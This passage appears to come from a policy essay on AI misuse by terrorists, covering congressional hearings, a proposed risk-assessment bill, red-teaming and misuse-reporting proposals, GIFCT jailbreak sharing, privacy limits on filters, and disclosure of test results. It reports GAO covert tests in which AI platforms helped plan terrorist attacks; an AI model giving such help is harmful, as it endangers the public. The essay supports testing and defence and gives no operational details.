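Congress has shown more interest in terrorism. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's covert tests, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January and plans an early hearing on AI risks. In November 2025 the House passed a bill that would require yearly assessments of terrorists' use of generative AI. The Senate had not voted on it when MeriTalk published *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*, which reports that GAO had agreed to a wider review of the subject but was waiting for staff.

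Even that bill may leave out the most common kinds of attack. According to Congress.wiki's summary of the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, each assessment must review incidents in which AI helped to spread extremist messages or enhance chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. A shooting or car bombing planned with a chatbot fits neither description, although the government could include it.

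In August 2026 Heath proposed three ways to address terrorism in AI governance. Governments, companies and specialists would regularly red-team models for terrorist misuse. A dedicated system would collect, check and share reports of such misuse. Official AI bodies would also get permanent staff and funding to work on terrorism. Heath runs a company that works on red-teaming and governance, so he may benefit if others adopt his plan. However, readers can easily check the gaps he describes in the published frameworks.

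The checking stage is the hardest part of the proposal. If a company, a police force and an intelligence agency each pass on the same former fighter's story, an analyst may count it as three reports. To prevent this, the system would have to record the original source of every claim. It should also record which cases each organisation found without a tip-off, so that researchers can still use the overlap between organisations to estimate how many cases they all missed.

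### Rare catastrophes and ordinary attacks

The case for concentrating on catastrophic weapons is that they could kill so many people. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI helps someone cause an epidemic that kills ten million people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. If AI also adds 100 deaths a year through ordinary attacks, cutting the epidemic risk by a tenth would save 100 lives a year on average, while cutting ordinary attacks by a tenth would save 10. Society also needs to improve its safeguards before epidemics of this size happen, rather than learn from a few of them first.

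But nobody can measure the chance of such an epidemic. If it is one in a million, the expected deaths fall to ten a year and ordinary attacks become the larger problem. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) argues that attention to the most dangerous possibilities can lead governments and companies to neglect the most likely ones. Investigators can also examine real conventional attacks to find out whether a safeguard failed. CSIS expects terrorists to rely mostly on commercial models and widely available tools, which companies can test now.

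This argument is partly about money and expert time, but a set of questions about bombs and guns costs far less than a laboratory trial, so a company that can afford the trial can usually afford both. Deciding what to do with the results is harder. Few people have a harmless need for detailed help with a dangerous virus, so a model can refuse most such requests without turning away many legitimate users. But most questions about drones, fireworks or crowded events are innocent. The case for testing models on conventional violence is therefore stronger than the case for making them refuse everything a terrorist might ask.

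### Sharing evidence without spreading instructions

The main industry scheme is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which nearly all the large AI developers or their parent companies have joined. Its members share hashes, short codes computed from known terrorist images and videos, so that a company can recognize a copy without receiving the original file. Hashes work badly for chatbot conversations because different wording produces a different code, and Heath notes that newly generated images can escape detection too. He wants members to share patterns of misuse and jailbreaks as well. But a list of working jailbreaks is dangerous if it leaks, so only the people who repair the safeguards should see the details.

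GIFCT also helps member companies' safety teams exchange experience, through sessions where they have discussed current threats, good practice and possible joint solutions (GIFCT, 2025). Public lists such as the AI Incident Database collect known cases, but mostly without the original conversations. The national security expert Rebecca Hersman has proposed a centre to combine evidence that agencies, companies and researchers now hold separately, according to the Washington Examiner.

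Privacy limits what such a centre could receive. Suppose a company has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. It builds a filter that detects 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The filter would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so reviewers would have to read about 100 innocent people's chats for each plotter they found. Researchers could avoid much of this intrusion by asking the company for totals, such as how many users repeated a request after a refusal. But they would have to trust the company's count, unless an independent auditor could check it.

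Secrecy causes similar problems with government evidence. War on the Rocks argues for sharing national-security intelligence with AI developers, which could help them work out whom to look for. But the developers might then be unable to explain publicly why they had changed a safeguard, and outsiders could not judge whether the intelligence was good. Even the figure of 19 recoveries in 23 nuclear thefts comes from a database that is not public. The House bill offers a reasonable compromise, with a public assessment and an optional classified annex.

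Researchers also face legal risks. In Britain it can be a crime to possess information that would be useful to a terrorist. Academic research can be a defence, but a researcher may still have to convince the police or a court that it applies. A team that keeps opening new accounts to imitate Boko Haram may break a company's terms and lose its access. Companies could reduce this risk by giving researchers written permission in advance, but a company that knows when the test will happen can prepare for it.

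Published test results can help attackers even without instructions, because they may reveal which product is easiest to misuse. GAO labelled the four platforms in its results table A to D, so attackers can't use the table to choose one. But customers can't use it to choose a safer one, and other researchers can't repeat the test on the platform that did worst. One solution is to give the company the full exchanges immediately, let vetted researchers read them in confidence, and name the product publicly once the company has fixed the fault. That won't work for an open-weight model, because its developer can't recall the faulty version.
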